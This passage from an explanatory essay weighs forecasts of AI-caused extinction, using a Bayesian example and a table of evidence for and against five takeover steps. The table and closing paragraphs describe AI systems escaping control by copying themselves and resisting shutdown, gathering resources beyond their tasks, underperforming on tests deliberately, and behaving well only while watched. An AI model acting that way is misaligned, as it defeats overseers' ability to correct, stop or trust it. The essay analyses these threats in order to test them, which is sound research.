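A forecast with a date can fail, but waiting for the date would teach us surprisingly little. Suppose someone can't decide between a forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and a sceptic who gives 1 per cent, and starts out thinking each equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here after ten years, her confidence in the first forecaster should become

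$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.99} \approx 48\%,$$

which is hardly a change from 50. A forecaster who had said 90 per cent would do much worse, falling to about 9 per cent. And if the pessimists were right, nobody would be left to record it.

Some forecasts also include a condition that could explain away their failure. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that superintelligence is "going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". If it never arrives, he could say those steps prevented it. Such a forecast can be reasonable. An engineer might say that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it, but the engineer can point to cracks and measure whether they are growing. Khlaaf's complaint is fair when people who predict extinction offer no comparable evidence.

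The scenario's five steps include claims that people can check before a catastrophe. When Nate Soares warns about escaped AIs, for instance, he assumes that they don't care about people and have a goal that running more computers would help them achieve. Researchers can look for both conditions in the systems companies are building now. For each step, the table gives one observation that would make it more believable and one that would make it less believable.

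| Step | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Progress keeps speeding up without more chips or staff | AI does nearly all the research, yet progress slows |
| Escape from control | A system copies itself to outside machines unprompted and keeps running after its developers try to stop it | Capable systems repeatedly pass up real chances to escape, or report them |
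| A want for resources | Agents go on gathering money or computing power after finishing their tasks | More capable agents take less than weaker ones do, even when their instructions don't forbid it |
| Conversion of matter | Automated factories make nearly all their own replacements, including chips | After decades of investment, such factories still depend on human labour |
| Displacement | People try to take back decisions from AI and can't | Governments regularly switch off or replace AI systems that run essential services |

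No single observation would settle whether a step in the scenario could happen, because a system might behave well only while it was weak or knew someone was watching. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but it had not caught one doing so on its own initiative.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of real incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to misbehave. METR's own inquiry into the July attack covered neither question.
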